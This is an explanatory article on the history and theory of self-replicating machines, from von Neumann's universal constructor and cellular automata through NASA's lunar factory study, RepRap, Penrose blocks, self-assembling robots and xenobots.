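# Self-replicating machines, from von Neumann's automata to RepRap and AI-run industry

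## What counts as a self-replicating machine?

A self-replicating machine builds a working copy of itself, which can then build further copies. Living cells do this, but no artificial machine has yet done it from raw materials without help, although engineers have built several that do part of it. Speculation about such machines began in the late 1600s, when philosophers were debating René Descartes's view of animals as machines, according to *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the subject. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of them in the late 1940s. *Robotic Self-Replication* (Moses and Chirikjian, 2020) describes two main motives for later work, which were to understand life by making an artificial version of it and to build up industry on the Moon or Mars from local material. The newest version of the idea concerns industry as a whole, with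 robots and AI doing the work that people do now.

### The trouble with trivial cases

The bare definition is too easy to satisfy. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the proceedings of a summer study whose members designed a self-copying factory for the Moon, describes a long row of identical industrial robots. The first one works, and each of the others is missing only a fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up. The second robot is now an exact duplicate of the first and can do the same for the next in the row, but somebody else did nearly all the work of building it.

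Von Neumann had seen this difficulty by 1949. In a passage quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the same history, he warned that choosing parts that are too large, with too many functions built in, defines the problem away. If the parts are too small, he said, the designer gets stuck on preliminary questions, such as where each atom goes. He offered only common sense as a guide to choosing a size in between. He also wanted to exclude crystals, which grow by repeating their own pattern, so he required that a replicator be able to pass on mutations as well as make another object like itself.

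The NASA team concluded that replication is a matter of degree. At the opposite extreme from the fuse robot, they imagined a machine that could copy itself from a completely disordered plasma containing equal amounts of every isotope. They suggested measuring a replicator by the length of the shortest program that can do the copying. By that measure, von Neumann's mathematical model needs about a million bits, and a lunar factory starting from raw soil needs up to about a million times more.

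A simpler measure comes from the roboticist Gregory Chirikjian. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, defines a "degree of self-replication":

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of each supplied part

Complexity here can be a crude count of components. The fuse robot scores barely above one, since the largest "part" it receives is a robot missing a single piece. A bacterium, which builds itself from amino acids, lipids and nucleotides, might score in the millions. Chirikjian puts the physical replicators built so far at tens or hundreds. When the parts differ widely in complexity, he would divide by the most complex one, so a single microprocessor among the supplies lowers the score. The score also depends on whether one counts solid pieces, assembly steps, energy or lines of program. The ratio is therefore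 better for ranking machines than for deciding whether a particular one counts as self-replicating.

### Copies, helpers and raw materials

The clearest vocabulary comes from the team behind RepRap, a 3D printer that prints some of its own parts. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) call a physical machine with moving parts a kinematic machine, to distinguish it from a simulation or a mathematical model. They note that no machine can make exact copies for ever, because information picks up errors as it is copied repeatedly. They therefore define replication as making a copy that falls within specified engineering tolerances and works as well as the original. Reproduction covers any approximate copy, even one with serious errors, so all living things reproduce, but not everything that reproduces also replicates.

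The stricter sense is worth keeping, although many writers treat the two words as synonyms, because if each copy is a little worse than its parent, the machines soon lose the ability to copy themselves. NASA's team planned a check for this, called the Fertility Test. A robot would assemble a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts, and the demonstration would be complete only when the duplicate had assembled another one.

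How much outside help a machine needs is separate from how accurately it copies itself. Autotrophic replication means replication from raw materials with no assistance, and Jones and colleagues reported that nobody had yet achieved it with an artificial machine. In assisted replication, people or other machines supply some of the parts or do some of the work. The RepRap team argued that needing assistance should not be seen as failure, because almost every natural species depends on others to survive and breed, as clover depends on the bee. Microbes that live on minerals alone are a tiny minority, and the team saw no reason for a machine on Earth to follow a strategy that so few species still use. This is a good argument for a printer in a house full of people, but, as the team recognised, it is much weaker for a machine on the Moon.

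The helpers' tasks also vary. A replicator has to make its parts and assemble them, and a machine may be able to do only one of these. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, describes a positioning arm that Matt Moses, a graduate student at the University of New Mexico, developed between 1999 and 2001. The arm was made of snap-together plastic blocks and could make the movements needed to assemble a duplicate from a stock of the same blocks. It could not make the blocks, which Moses cast from resin. RepRap, by contrast, makes parts but needs people to assemble them.

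Even "making parts from raw materials" requires deciding what counts as raw. The raw material could be a printed circuit board, a plain copper-coated board, or the copper, glass and epoxy resin needed to make one. Jones and colleagues leave the decision to what a reasonable person would say, as a court would. The NASA team instead set out a series of stages. The robot begins with finished parts, then receives only industrial stock such as bars, sheets and ingots, and at the last stage gets only minerals, ores and soil. Each stage adds new machines, which the system must also be able to copy.

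### One machine or a whole workshop

A replicator can be one machine or a collection of machines. In unit replication, a complete unit makes another, as a bacterium does. In unit growth, a collection of machines enlarges itself, although no machine in it can copy itself.

The standard example of unit growth is a machine shop. A lathe can turn the shafts for a new milling machine, and a milling machine can cut flat surfaces for a new lathe. Neither can build itself, but a shop with enough different tools might produce another of everything it contains. Von Neumann remarked that such a shop could in principle copy any machine, given time and raw materials. In 1980 William Bradley, then a consultant at NASA headquarters, investigated whether a shop could copy itself completely. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that he concluded it could, provided it had knowledgeable operators and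 adequate raw materials. Bradley's shop is an assisted replicator because it relies heavily on skilled machinists.

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, restates the example with robot arms in place of the machinists. It claims that electronics can now hold a machinist's intelligence, so a shop could copy itself from steel and a copy of its electronics. The shop would still have to get those electronics from outside.

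The main advantage of unit growth is that each machine can do less. Jones and colleagues note that traditional tools each do one kind of job, which severely limits what a single machine can make, so unit replication won't be possible until there is a very versatile manufacturing process. But a workshop that makes all its own tools may have to be very large, while a single self-replicating machine could be small enough to fit in a house.

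### Closure and vitamins

A system's closure is the share of its own needs for materials, parts, energy and instructions that it can meet. A system with full closure imports none of them. To check a factory for closure of parts, NASA's team would mentally take it apart, down to the last bearing, and ask whether the factory could make every piece. A factory with full closure still takes in sunlight and ore, but it collects them itself. Thermodynamics would forbid a factory completely sealed off from the world.

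Engineers call the items a replicator cannot make for itself vitamins, after the substances that an animal needs in small amounts and cannot make. NASA's examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These weigh little and are hard to manufacture, so a designer may prefer to ship them in. For space projects, Chirikjian recommends bringing computers and lasers from Earth and making heavy structural parts from local material. He adds that this is safer, because the replicator stops if the imports stop.

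Closure is usually measured by weight, which can mislead because a machine that makes nearly all of its own mass may still depend on bought parts that are the hardest to make. A reader commented under *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* that these bought parts, known as vitamins, are worth far more per kilogram than the steel.

### Why copying leads to doubling

If every machine builds one copy of itself in a fixed time, and every copy goes on to do the same, the number of machines doubles again and again:

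N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

N₀ is the starting number of machines, t is the time elapsed, and T is the doubling time. Starting from one machine with a doubling time of a year, there are 2 machines after one year, 4 after two, 1,024 after ten and just over a million after twenty. An ordinary factory making one machine a year would have produced twenty by then, none of them able to build anything.

The doubling time matters more than the number of machines at the start. If the population starts with one machine and doubles every six months, it passes a million in ten years. If it doubles every two years, it reaches only 32 in the same period. Starting with ten machines instead of one saves a little over three doublings, whatever the doubling time.

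Self-replication appealed to people who plan very large projects in remote places because they would pay to design, build and deliver only the first set of equipment, the seed, and the machines would build the rest on site. *Self-Reproducing Machines* mentions desalinating sea water, capturing solar energy and mining asteroids as possible uses. For these uses, the machines must also make something other than themselves. Freitas and Merkle distinguish productive replicators, which can do both, from nonproductive ones, which can only copy themselves and which they compare to viruses. Nearly all of today's industrial machinery belongs to their remaining class, which makes other products but cannot copy itself.

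The formula assumes that T stays constant, but it might not, because machines break down and the nearest ore runs out. Crowding can also slow growth. Taneja and Walsh, two members of the NASA study, argued that units packed side by side on flat ground can double only for as many generations as each unit has sides. After that, the units in the middle are boxed in and growth follows the square of the time. The team replied that a factory could leave corridors for materials and communication. Vitamins also limit growth. If each new machine needs one imported chip and ten chips arrive each year, at most ten new machines can be built each year, however many existing machines are available to build them.

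### Copying a program is a different problem

Computer programs have copied themselves for decades. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray developed in the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory and competed for space and processor time. *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of the same history, describes how some evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' code to reproduce. Outside the laboratory, Robert Morris's worm spread across the Internet in November 1988 and did widespread damage.

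None of these programs made a computer. Each copy filled existing memory on a machine that a factory had built and a power station was running. A self-copying program resembles the fuse robot because its surroundings contain nearly everything that the copy needs. In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything that a replicator needs from outside itself, and he judged the replicator's independence by how complex the frame had to be. A program's frame includes a working computer, so programs can double in seconds, but only until they have filled the computers that exist. A physical replicator must find matter and energy for every copy and build it.

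A thing that copies itself also differs from a thing that its surroundings copy. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the difficulty of von Neumann's problem lies in the word "self", though the problem can look trivial now that anyone can duplicate a file. When a user copies a document, the operating system makes the copy.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, tries to make that distinction exact. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes state by a fixed rule that depends on its own state and its neighbours' states. Suppose the rule is that any cell next to a 1 becomes a 1. The 1s spread across the grid because of the rule alone, without any cell building anything. Doubrovinski's test is to alter an object and observe its offspring. A true self-reproducer has a code and a machine. Its offspring inherit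 changes to the code but not to the machine, and removing the machine stops the code from being copied. He proves that the test excludes the spreading 1s. His argument that it admits von Neumann's own construction depends on certain stated assumptions, so the definition is still a proposal.

### The main proposals in order

Von Neumann had a general design by 1948 and later worked it out in detail for a cellular automaton. In 1958 the geneticist Lionel Penrose published the block machines he had devised with his son Roger, wooden pieces that hook together into copies of a starting group when the surface under them shakes. A 1980 NASA summer study designed a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton seed. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would build structures by positioning reactive molecules. Adrian Bowyer invented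 RepRap at the University of Bath, and Jones and colleagues described it in 2011. People assemble the machine themselves, and its design is freely available.

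## How can a machine build a copy of itself?

Von Neumann helped design the EDVAC, an early stored-program computer, and Ferrarini (2025), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automaton*, traces his interest in self-replication to the hope of building better computers. He wanted one theory to cover both computers and nervous systems, which could do things that no computer of the 1940s could. Organisms also copy themselves, which machines did not, and there were two arguments that machines never could.

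### Two reasons to think it impossible

Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated ones. A machine tool, by contrast, is more complicated than the parts it makes. Von Neumann gave the general argument in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a paper he presented at a symposium in September 1948. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus the mechanisms that interpret the description and do the work. The parent therefore seems bound to be more complicated than its offspring, and each generation should be simpler than the last.

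The other objection is that self-copying leads to an infinite regress. A machine that builds a copy of itself from a description has that description as one of its parts. A complete description of the machine must therefore include a description of the description, and so on.

Von Neumann later put this in numerical form, in a manuscript that Arthur Burks of the University of Michigan completed and published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. If a machine fills a rectangle of squares on a grid, and its description lists the state of every square with a comma between entries, the description takes up at least twice as many squares as the machine, plus twelve. A machine of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 squares, and its description needs at least 20,012, so the machine can't contain its own description.

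### The construction

Von Neumann borrowed his answer from Alan Turing, who in 1936 had described a universal computing machine. It can do whatever any other computing machine would do, if given a coded description of that machine. Turing's machine only writes symbols on a tape, but von Neumann wanted one that built other machines from the same kinds of parts it was made of.

Write d(X) for the description of a machine X, recorded on something like a punched tape. The construction needs three devices:

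- A, the constructor, builds X when someone gives it d(X), whatever X may be.
- B, the copier, makes a duplicate of any description.
- C, the controller, makes A build X, then makes B copy d(X), then attaches the copy to the new X and releases the pair.

Call the three together D, so that D = A + B + C. If D receives the description of some machine X, it produces X with d(X) attached. Nothing prevents X from being D itself, and the process then runs as follows:

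1. At the start there is one D, carrying d(D).
2. A reads d(D) and builds a second D, which carries nothing.
3. B copies d(D).
4. C attaches the copy to the second D and lets it go.

There are now two machines, each consisting of D with d(D), and each can repeat the process. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann described a version with the same result in which B first makes two copies of the description, because the constructor uses up the description as it reads it.

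The argument isn't circular, because von Neumann defined A and B without reference to any particular X and defined C to work for every X. He was therefore free to choose an X that contained all three. None of the three can replicate by itself, and C only switches the other two on, joins things and cuts them loose.

### Reading the description and copying it

There is no regress, because d(D) describes only D, the machine without its tape. A follows this description as instructions for building the offspring, and B makes the offspring's tape by copying the parent's mark by mark, without interpreting it. Both steps are necessary, since an offspring without a tape could not reproduce, and copying alone would produce only a second tape.

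The same step answers the argument about declining complexity. A can build something larger than itself because it receives a longer description, and B can copy a tape of any length. Von Neumann concluded that a machine above a certain minimum size can build one as complex as itself or more so, and that complexity must fall from parent to offspring only below that size. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate and said the figure would depend on how one defined a part.

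Von Neumann gave several reasons for having the machine copy a description of itself, stored on a tape, instead of copying its own body directly. In the 1949 lectures, his reason was convenience. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, so a copier would have trouble keeping track of which ones it had already dealt with, whereas a tape runs in a line. He later gave a deeper reason. The copier has to prod each part to find out what state it is in, and prodding a working machine, unlike examining a tape, may set off other parts and change the thing being copied.

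Von Neumann suspected, but didn't prove, that a machine copying itself without a description would run into logical paradoxes of self-reference. His suspicion was too broad, because in the 1970s Richard Laing described automata that replicate by inspecting themselves.

### How changes become heritable

D with d(D) makes only more of itself. To make it useful, von Neumann added another machine, F, to the description. D with d(D + F) builds a new D and an F, and gives the new D a copy of the whole description. F can be anything that A can build, so the replicator can also manufacture a product.

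The addition also allows inheritance. A random change has different effects depending on where it falls:

- A change to the body of A, B or C usually stops the machine from copying itself properly. C might fail to start A at the right moment, for example.
- A change to the part of the tape that describes D produces a defective offspring, which is probably sterile.
- A change to the part that describes F does no harm to replication. The offspring makes a different product, F′, and so do all its descendants.

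Von Neumann compared the last case to a non-lethal mutation. It met his requirement that a replicator be able to pass on mutations.

This matters for evolution because the tape can change while the machinery that reads and copies it stays the same. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, argued in 1979 that a more complex organism can evolve through modified and extended instructions alone, without a redesign of the basic biochemistry of life.

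Von Neumann showed that a simple machine can build a more complicated one if it has the right description, but he did not claim to have shown how better descriptions would arise. He listed evolution as the last of five questions about automata and left only a few remarks on it. He said one obstacle was that nobody had defined "efficiency" clearly enough to say that one automaton was an improvement on another.

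### The comparison with DNA

Von Neumann pointed out in 1948 that the description does roughly the work of a gene, and that B performs the basic act of reproduction by duplicating the genetic material. Nobody yet knew the structure of DNA. Later work in molecular biology found a similar division of labour, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* sets out part by part:

| In the automaton | In a living cell |
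|---|---|
| A, the constructor | Ribosomes, which build proteins, and the mechanisms that support them |
| B, the copier | DNA polymerases, the enzymes that copy DNA |
| C, the controller | Molecules that switch genes on and off |
| d(D), the description | The DNA that carries the genome |

The strongest resemblance between a cell and von Neumann's automaton is that both use their description in two ways. In a cell, ribosomes build proteins from a working copy of a gene's sequence, and polymerases duplicate the same sequence for the next generation without translating it.

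The comparison has limits. Von Neumann's tape specifies every part of the offspring, but he thought that a natural gene probably contains only general cues, which work because the gene acts inside an existing organism. A cell also keeps working as it grows and divides, whereas von Neumann's machine assembles an inactive copy beside itself and then switches it on.

### A machine in a store of loose parts

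The argument so far assumes that A, B and C can exist. To show that they could, von Neumann had to say what they were made of and how they worked. His first attempt, the kinematic model, was an imagined machine with moving parts. He gave his most detailed description of it to a small group of friends in June 1948, and Burks later reconstructed it from the audience's notes and memories.

The machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of eight kinds of loose parts. Four kinds process signals. One fires if any input is active, one fires only if both inputs are active, one fires if the first is active and the second is not, and one produces signals. The other four are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that shrinks to nothing when stimulated, an organ that welds two parts together, and an organ that cuts them apart.

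The machine joins two girders by placing one muscle between them and another between the joint and a welding organ. Both muscles contract to pull the girders and welder together, the welder fires, and the muscles return to their original length. The machine identifies a part that bumps into it by using two protruding contacts to test how the part responds to a pulse. A signalling part passes the pulse on, a girder doesn't, and a muscle contracts. The tape is also made of girders, joined in a zigzag chain where an extra girder at a joint means 1 and a bare joint means 0.

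Von Neumann left energy out of this first design, although he thought of adding a battery later as another kind of part. He didn't say how the muscles themselves would be attached and detached.

Von Neumann gave the model up because the movement of parts was hard to describe exactly and had little to do with the question he was asking. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, agreed that it wasn't worth the trouble, because the moving parts were too unlike real physics and chemistry to be interesting in themselves and didn't help explain the logic of organisation and control. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a grid of cells instead. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, von Neumann first imagined the grid in three dimensions and bought the largest available box of Tinker Toys to build it, but two colleagues then showed him how to do it in two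 dimensions.

### The cellular automaton with 29 states

The new model was a cellular automaton, in which nothing moves. Its cells are the squares of an endless grid, and they all follow the same rule. Each cell's neighbours are the four cells that share an edge with it. A machine is a pattern of cell states, and building one means putting a blank region of the grid into the right pattern.

Each cell can be in any of 29 states, which fall into five groups:

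| Group | Number of states | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Unexcitable | 1 | Blank space, which also insulates working cells from each other |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Wires that carry pulses up, down, left or right, each either active or quiet |
| Special transmission | 8 | Similar wires, whose pulses can erase ordinary wires and confluent cells |
| Confluent | 4 | Junctions that fire only when every ordinary wire pointing into them is active, and that can split a signal |
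| Sensitised | 8 | Temporary stages between a blank cell and a finished one |

Pulses carry information along the wires and also build new parts. A pulse that reaches a blank cell puts it into a sensitised state, and the pulses and gaps over the next three or four time steps determine what it becomes. With 1 for a pulse and 0 for a gap, the sequence 1111 makes a confluent cell, 1010 makes an ordinary wire pointing down, and 10000 makes one pointing right. Pulses from special wires turn ordinary wires and confluent cells back into blanks, and pulses from ordinary wires do the same to special wires. A machine can therefore make or remove any working part by sending the right sequence of pulses.

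The constructing arm builds the new machine at a distance. The arm is two adjacent rows of cells, one of ordinary wire and one of special wire, running from the machine into blank space. The machine sends pulses down the two rows in turn to erase and rebuild the cells at the tip. It first extends the arm across the site of the new machine. It then draws the arm back, leaving two finished cells behind at each step, and sweeps the site row by row until the pattern is complete. Finally, it starts the new machine by sending a single pulse into its bottom left corner.

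The machine also uses construction to read its tape. A blank cell stands for 0 and a downward wire for 1. To read a cell, the machine sends in the sequence 10101. If the cell is a wire, all five signals come out on the other side. If the cell is blank, the first four signals turn it into a wire, and only the last pulse gets through. Reading a 0 destroys it, so the machine has to write it again.

With the tape, the arm and a control unit, von Neumann had a plan for a universal constructor, which can build any machine describable in a given set of parts if it has the description. The machine must be quiet until a pulse starts it, because an active machine might interfere with its own construction while half built. Some patterns can't be built at all, such as a single sensitised cell in a ring of quiet confluent cells. Requiring machines to start quiet doesn't invalidate the proof, because the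 constructor itself can start quiet and is therefore one of the machines it can build.

Because the model leaves out movement, a machine can't shift to a new place. Von Neumann observed that moving one across the grid would be about as complicated as copying it. A machine that makes several offspring has to place each at a different distance and calculate the positions so that no descendant ever builds on top of another.

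Von Neumann worked on the manuscript from autumn 1952 until sometime in 1953 and had not finished it when he died in 1957. Burks filled in the remaining steps of the design.

### Smaller replicators and the first computer run

Von Neumann's machine was far too large to simulate on the computers of his day. *From Idea to Reality* cites a 1955 estimate that one machine and its tape would take up about 200,000 cells, and a simulation would need room for at least two. Later researchers therefore asked how much of the machinery was necessary.

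Edgar Codd, a British computer scientist, showed in 1968 that eight states per cell were enough for a universal computer and constructor. His cells were simpler than von Neumann's, but the machine he designed from them was still enormous.

In 1984, Christopher Langton made the machine itself small by giving up universal construction. His replicator, also in a grid with eight states per cell, is a square loop of 86 cells with a short arm, and it copies itself in 151 steps. A string of signals circulates inside the loop, between two walls of sheath cells. Where the arm joins the loop, each signal splits into two copies. One keeps circulating, and the other travels to the tip of the arm and makes it grow longer or turn left. The string goes round several times, so the arm grows one side after another until it has turned three corners and run into itself. The new loop closes with a set of signals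 already inside, the connection between the loops breaks, and both grow new arms.

Langton's loop still uses its description twice, because the tip of the arm carries out the signals and the junction duplicates them. It needs no universal constructor because its signals have to specify only one shape. One side of the square and a left turn, repeated four times, make the whole loop, and the grid's rule handles details such as building the sheath. Langton argued that universal construction was too strict a test of self-replication, since no known organism could pass it. Barry McMullin, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, called universal construction "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to replicate.

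That is right if copying is the only aim, but the loop lacks what made von Neumann's design interesting. It has no equivalent of F, so it builds only loops, and most changes to its signals stop it from working. A loop of 86 cells also doesn't refute von Neumann's guess of millions of parts. His minimum was for machines that could build their equals or superiors from simple parts, while Langton wrote his grid's rule to suit the loop.

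Umberto Pesavento, working with Renato Nobili, produced the first computer implementation of von Neumann's own design in 1995. It used 32 cell states instead of 29, and the extra states made it easier for signals to cross. In the original grid, wires can't simply cross, so von Neumann had to send coded signals through a shared channel. The body of Pesavento's machine fits into a rectangle of 97 by 170 cells, while the tape that describes it is about 145,000 cells long and makes up most of the replicator. Making one copy takes roughly 63 billion steps, most of them spent reading and copying the tape.

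### What von Neumann left out

Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that by starting from a list of ready-made parts, he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. The kinematic machine has an unlimited supply of girders and muscles and never has to make them. Construction is even easier in the cellular model, where the right pulses turn any blank cell into any component, so there is no ore to refine and no part to shape or carry.

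The machine also needs no energy supply, since pulses travel along any length of wire without weakening and building a cell uses no fuel. Its parts don't wear out, and a wire lasts until a pulse of the right kind erases it. The machine therefore has no means of repairing itself, and *From Idea to Reality* notes that outside damage would easily disable it. Von Neumann required the surrounding space to be inactive, because a machine that ran into another active pattern would malfunction in ways he couldn't predict. He didn't address how the first machine would come into existence.

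The grid is also free of errors, because its rule is deterministic. Real machines make errors, and the tape is long enough for even a low error rate to matter. If a copier made an average of one random error per million cells, about one in seven copies of a 145,000-cell tape would contain at least one error.

Von Neumann considered unreliable machines in general in the discussion after his 1948 paper. He imagined a computer that makes one error per 10 billion operations and has to carry out a trillion. It would make about a hundred errors and be useless. If three such computers compare results after every operation and use the majority result, the chance of failure over the whole calculation falls to about one in 33 million. A replicator could use the same method, but it would have to build three times as much machinery. Von Neumann also planned a probabilistic model of self-replication,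 in which cells would sometimes change state at random, but no completed work on it is known.

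## What have machines copied when their parts were ready-made?

Most people who have built physical replicators have supplied them with finished parts, as von Neumann did in his kinematic model. Their machines differ in how much each part could already do and how much a person helped during the copying.

### Blocks and railway cars

Lionel Penrose wanted to know how the earliest living things might have copied themselves, so he looked for the simplest objects that could do it. He and his son Roger worked "without the encumbrance of prefabricated units such as wheels and photoelectric cells", as Lionel wrote in *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself* (1959).

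Their first replicator, from 1957, has two kinds of block, A and B, made of plywood or hard rubber. The blocks slide along a track and can't pass one another. A level block can't hook onto its neighbour, but two tilted blocks of different kinds can, and they stay tilted once joined. If someone shakes a track of loose blocks, they knock together but never link unless the track also holds a joined pair, the seed. A loose block that collides with the seed tips into the right position and can then hook onto a block of the other kind. The shaking supplies the energy, and the joined blocks store some of it by staying tilted.

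The two blocks can join in either order, and *From Idea to Reality* notes that copies always keep the order of the seed, so an A-B seed produces only A-B pairs. Each pair therefore passes on one piece of information, its order, without a tape or a controller. Copying can continue as long as loose blocks of both kinds remain. A person makes the blocks, puts in the seed and shakes the track. The mathematician Edward Moore built his own set in 1962 and, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found that it worked reasonably well.

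Penrose later designed a version that could move on a flat surface. Each unit is a column of five stacked blocks with hooks, levers and ratchets, and the seed is two columns held together by two hooks. When a loose column joins the seed, it releases one of these hooks and sets a catch that leaves room for only one more column. When that column joins, it releases the second hook, and the four columns split down the middle into two pairs. Each pair has one old column and one new one, much as each copy of a DNA molecule has one old strand and one new one.

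Homer Jacobson, a chemistry professor at Brooklyn College, used far more elaborate parts. In 1958 he published a replicator built on a model railway. Two types of car circulated singly on an oval track with several sidings. The A cars carried the copying instructions in a mechanism inspired by the punched card, and the B cars could detect other cars and switch the points. Jacobson placed a seed, an A car with a B car behind it, on one siding. The seed picked out one A car and one B car as they passed and switched the points to send them to the next siding, where they formed a second pair.

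Every loose A car already carried the instructions, so the railway never had to copy its own description, as the copier did in von Neumann's design. Jacobson sketched but didn't build versions that would copy the instructions, lay their own sidings or produce more than one offspring. He acknowledged the weakness of such models, calling them "simple assemblies of complex parts", the reverse of living things. He suggested rating them by an "elegance factor" that would rise as the parts and the surroundings became simpler. The Penrose blocks would score higher than his railway.

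### Robots that collect their own parts

Matt Moses's snap-together arm came closer to von Neumann's kinematic machine because it reached for its parts and put them in place. Jones and colleagues report that it used 16 types of part, that its structure wasn't stiff enough, and that it needed outside help to finish a copy.

At Johns Hopkins University, Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian made assembly easier by using fewer and larger parts. Their 2002 robot relied on three fixed assembly stations. A year later, with help from Andrew Cushing, a local high-school student, they built a robot that joined the parts itself. In *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system* (2003), the three described it as the first fully autonomous self-replicating robot they knew of.

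The robot consists of four pieces: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. Someone sets out four matching pieces at known places on a surface of two metres by three, marked with painted lines. The robot then works as follows:

1. It follows a line to the right tread and grips it.
2. It carries the tread along a second line to a silver spot, where the new controller is waiting, and pushes the two together.
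3. It fetches the left tread and then the gripper in the same way.
4. It returns to its starting point.

Magnets and shaped blocks guide the pieces into position, so the robot doesn't have to be very precise. One cycle takes 135 seconds. The new robot switches itself on 20 seconds after it is completed, follows the line to the starting point and begins the same procedure. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Suthakorn as saying that the robot made slight gripping errors in a few of more than 20 trials, when pieces were badly placed, and that all the replicas could also complete the process. By that account, the robot passed NASA's Fertility Test.

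This is good evidence that a robot can assemble a working copy of itself that can then assemble another, but the robot had very little left to assemble. In a paper on copying control circuits, Suthakorn and Chirikjian wrote that a truly self-replicating robot would have to assemble all of its own subsystems from the most basic components. Lee and Chirikjian (2007), in *Robotic self-replication*, took a small step toward this with a robot that assembled its copy from six simpler subsystems.

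The Johns Hopkins robot also needed each piece to be in the right place. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) addressed that problem with robotic blocks that link through powered hooks. *Machines making other machines* (2005) describes how a chain of these blocks copied its own sequence from loose blocks that arrived at random, as a cell copies DNA from drifting molecules.

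In the same year, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a replicator made of identical cubes. Each cube is split along a diagonal, and one half can rotate against the other, so a stack of cubes can bend like an arm. Electromagnets on the faces let the stack pick up and release cubes. According to Jones and colleagues, a stack could build another stack if it was given similar cubes. Protein's *First Self-Cloning Robot* adds that each 10-centimetre cube has a microprocessor and the same instructions, which tell it how to connect and turn based on its links to the others. As on Jacobson's railway, the program arrives with the parts, so the machine doesn't need to copy it.

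### Clusters of frog cells

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, used living cells as the parts. They took the cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and the resulting clusters became known as xenobots. In salt water, the cells gather into spheres of about 3,000, which after three days grow cilia, small hairs that let them swim. The researchers put the spheres in a dish with 60,000 loose cells. As the spheres swam, they pushed loose cells into clusters of about 50, which began to swim and could make clusters of their own. These figures come from the news site Inverse.

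The process soon stopped. Ordinary spheres produced only one generation of offspring in four of five trials, and two in the fifth. Douglas Blackiston, the team's developmental biologist, told IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, that each generation was slightly smaller than the one before. The team then had a computer search for a better shape for the first parents, and it produced a C shape that resembles Pac-Man. According to a University of Vermont release, the C-shaped parents led to great-great-grandchildren, or four generations of offspring. Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* gives three generations for ordinary xenobots and five for the C-shaped ones, which would match the other figures if it counted the parents.

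The improved C shape helps the first parents make better piles, but their offspring are roundish clumps that don't inherit it. An experimenter also has to supply fresh cells, and xenobots die within two weeks.

Scientists and journalists have argued about whether to call this replication. Kriegman and colleagues did so because the new clusters looked and moved like the old ones. Michael Levin, a biologist on the team, told Grow by Ginkgo (2022), "It really is replication." According to Pioneer Works, John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica, argued that the xenobots don't make true copies of themselves and only organise other cells into smaller clusters.

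Some developmental biologists had a different complaint, that xenobots were just animal caps under a new name. An animal cap is the ball that forms from tissue cut from a frog embryo, and these biologists have made them for decades. Pioneer Works replies that the team also designed and sculpted new forms, some containing muscle tissue. That is a fair answer to the biologists, but it doesn't address Timmer's objection. The team doesn't agree on its own vocabulary either. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Blackiston says he avoids the word "xenobot" because it isn't a technical term.

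Timmer is right if replication means making a copy that works as well as the original, because the clusters shrink with each generation and then stop. They still fit the RepRap team's looser term, reproduction.

### Modular robots since 2024

Recent experiments have returned to electronic modules. *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, 2024) describes an MIT robot that walks like an inchworm and builds structures from small open-framed blocks. Its eight modules are two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. An earlier design held its modules together with magnets, which were too weak for the robot to build another one. The new modules solder themselves together with heaters on their circuit boards, and each joint takes about six minutes to melt and cool.

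A person fed in the modules one at a time, and the robot stacked them into a second robot. After the first module was in place, someone connected it to a power supply. When the new robot became too tall for its builder to reach the next position, it bent to bring that position within reach. Once it was complete, the two robots built a small beam strong enough to hold one of them. A central computer planned all the movements. In separate walking tests, 7.1% of steps failed, mainly because the robot couldn't detect a bad step. If failures were independent, a robot working alone would have only about a 48% chance of taking ten steps without one.

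The MIT robot also could not carry blocks while it walked. A later inchworm robot, described in *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025), has block carriers, and two of these robots can pass a block between them.

Lipson, by then at Columbia University, worked with colleagues on robots that grow. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes the bars they built, called Truss Links, which have magnets at both ends and can lengthen by about half. Six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it over 66.5% faster down a slope. It could also drop a bar with a dead battery and replace it.

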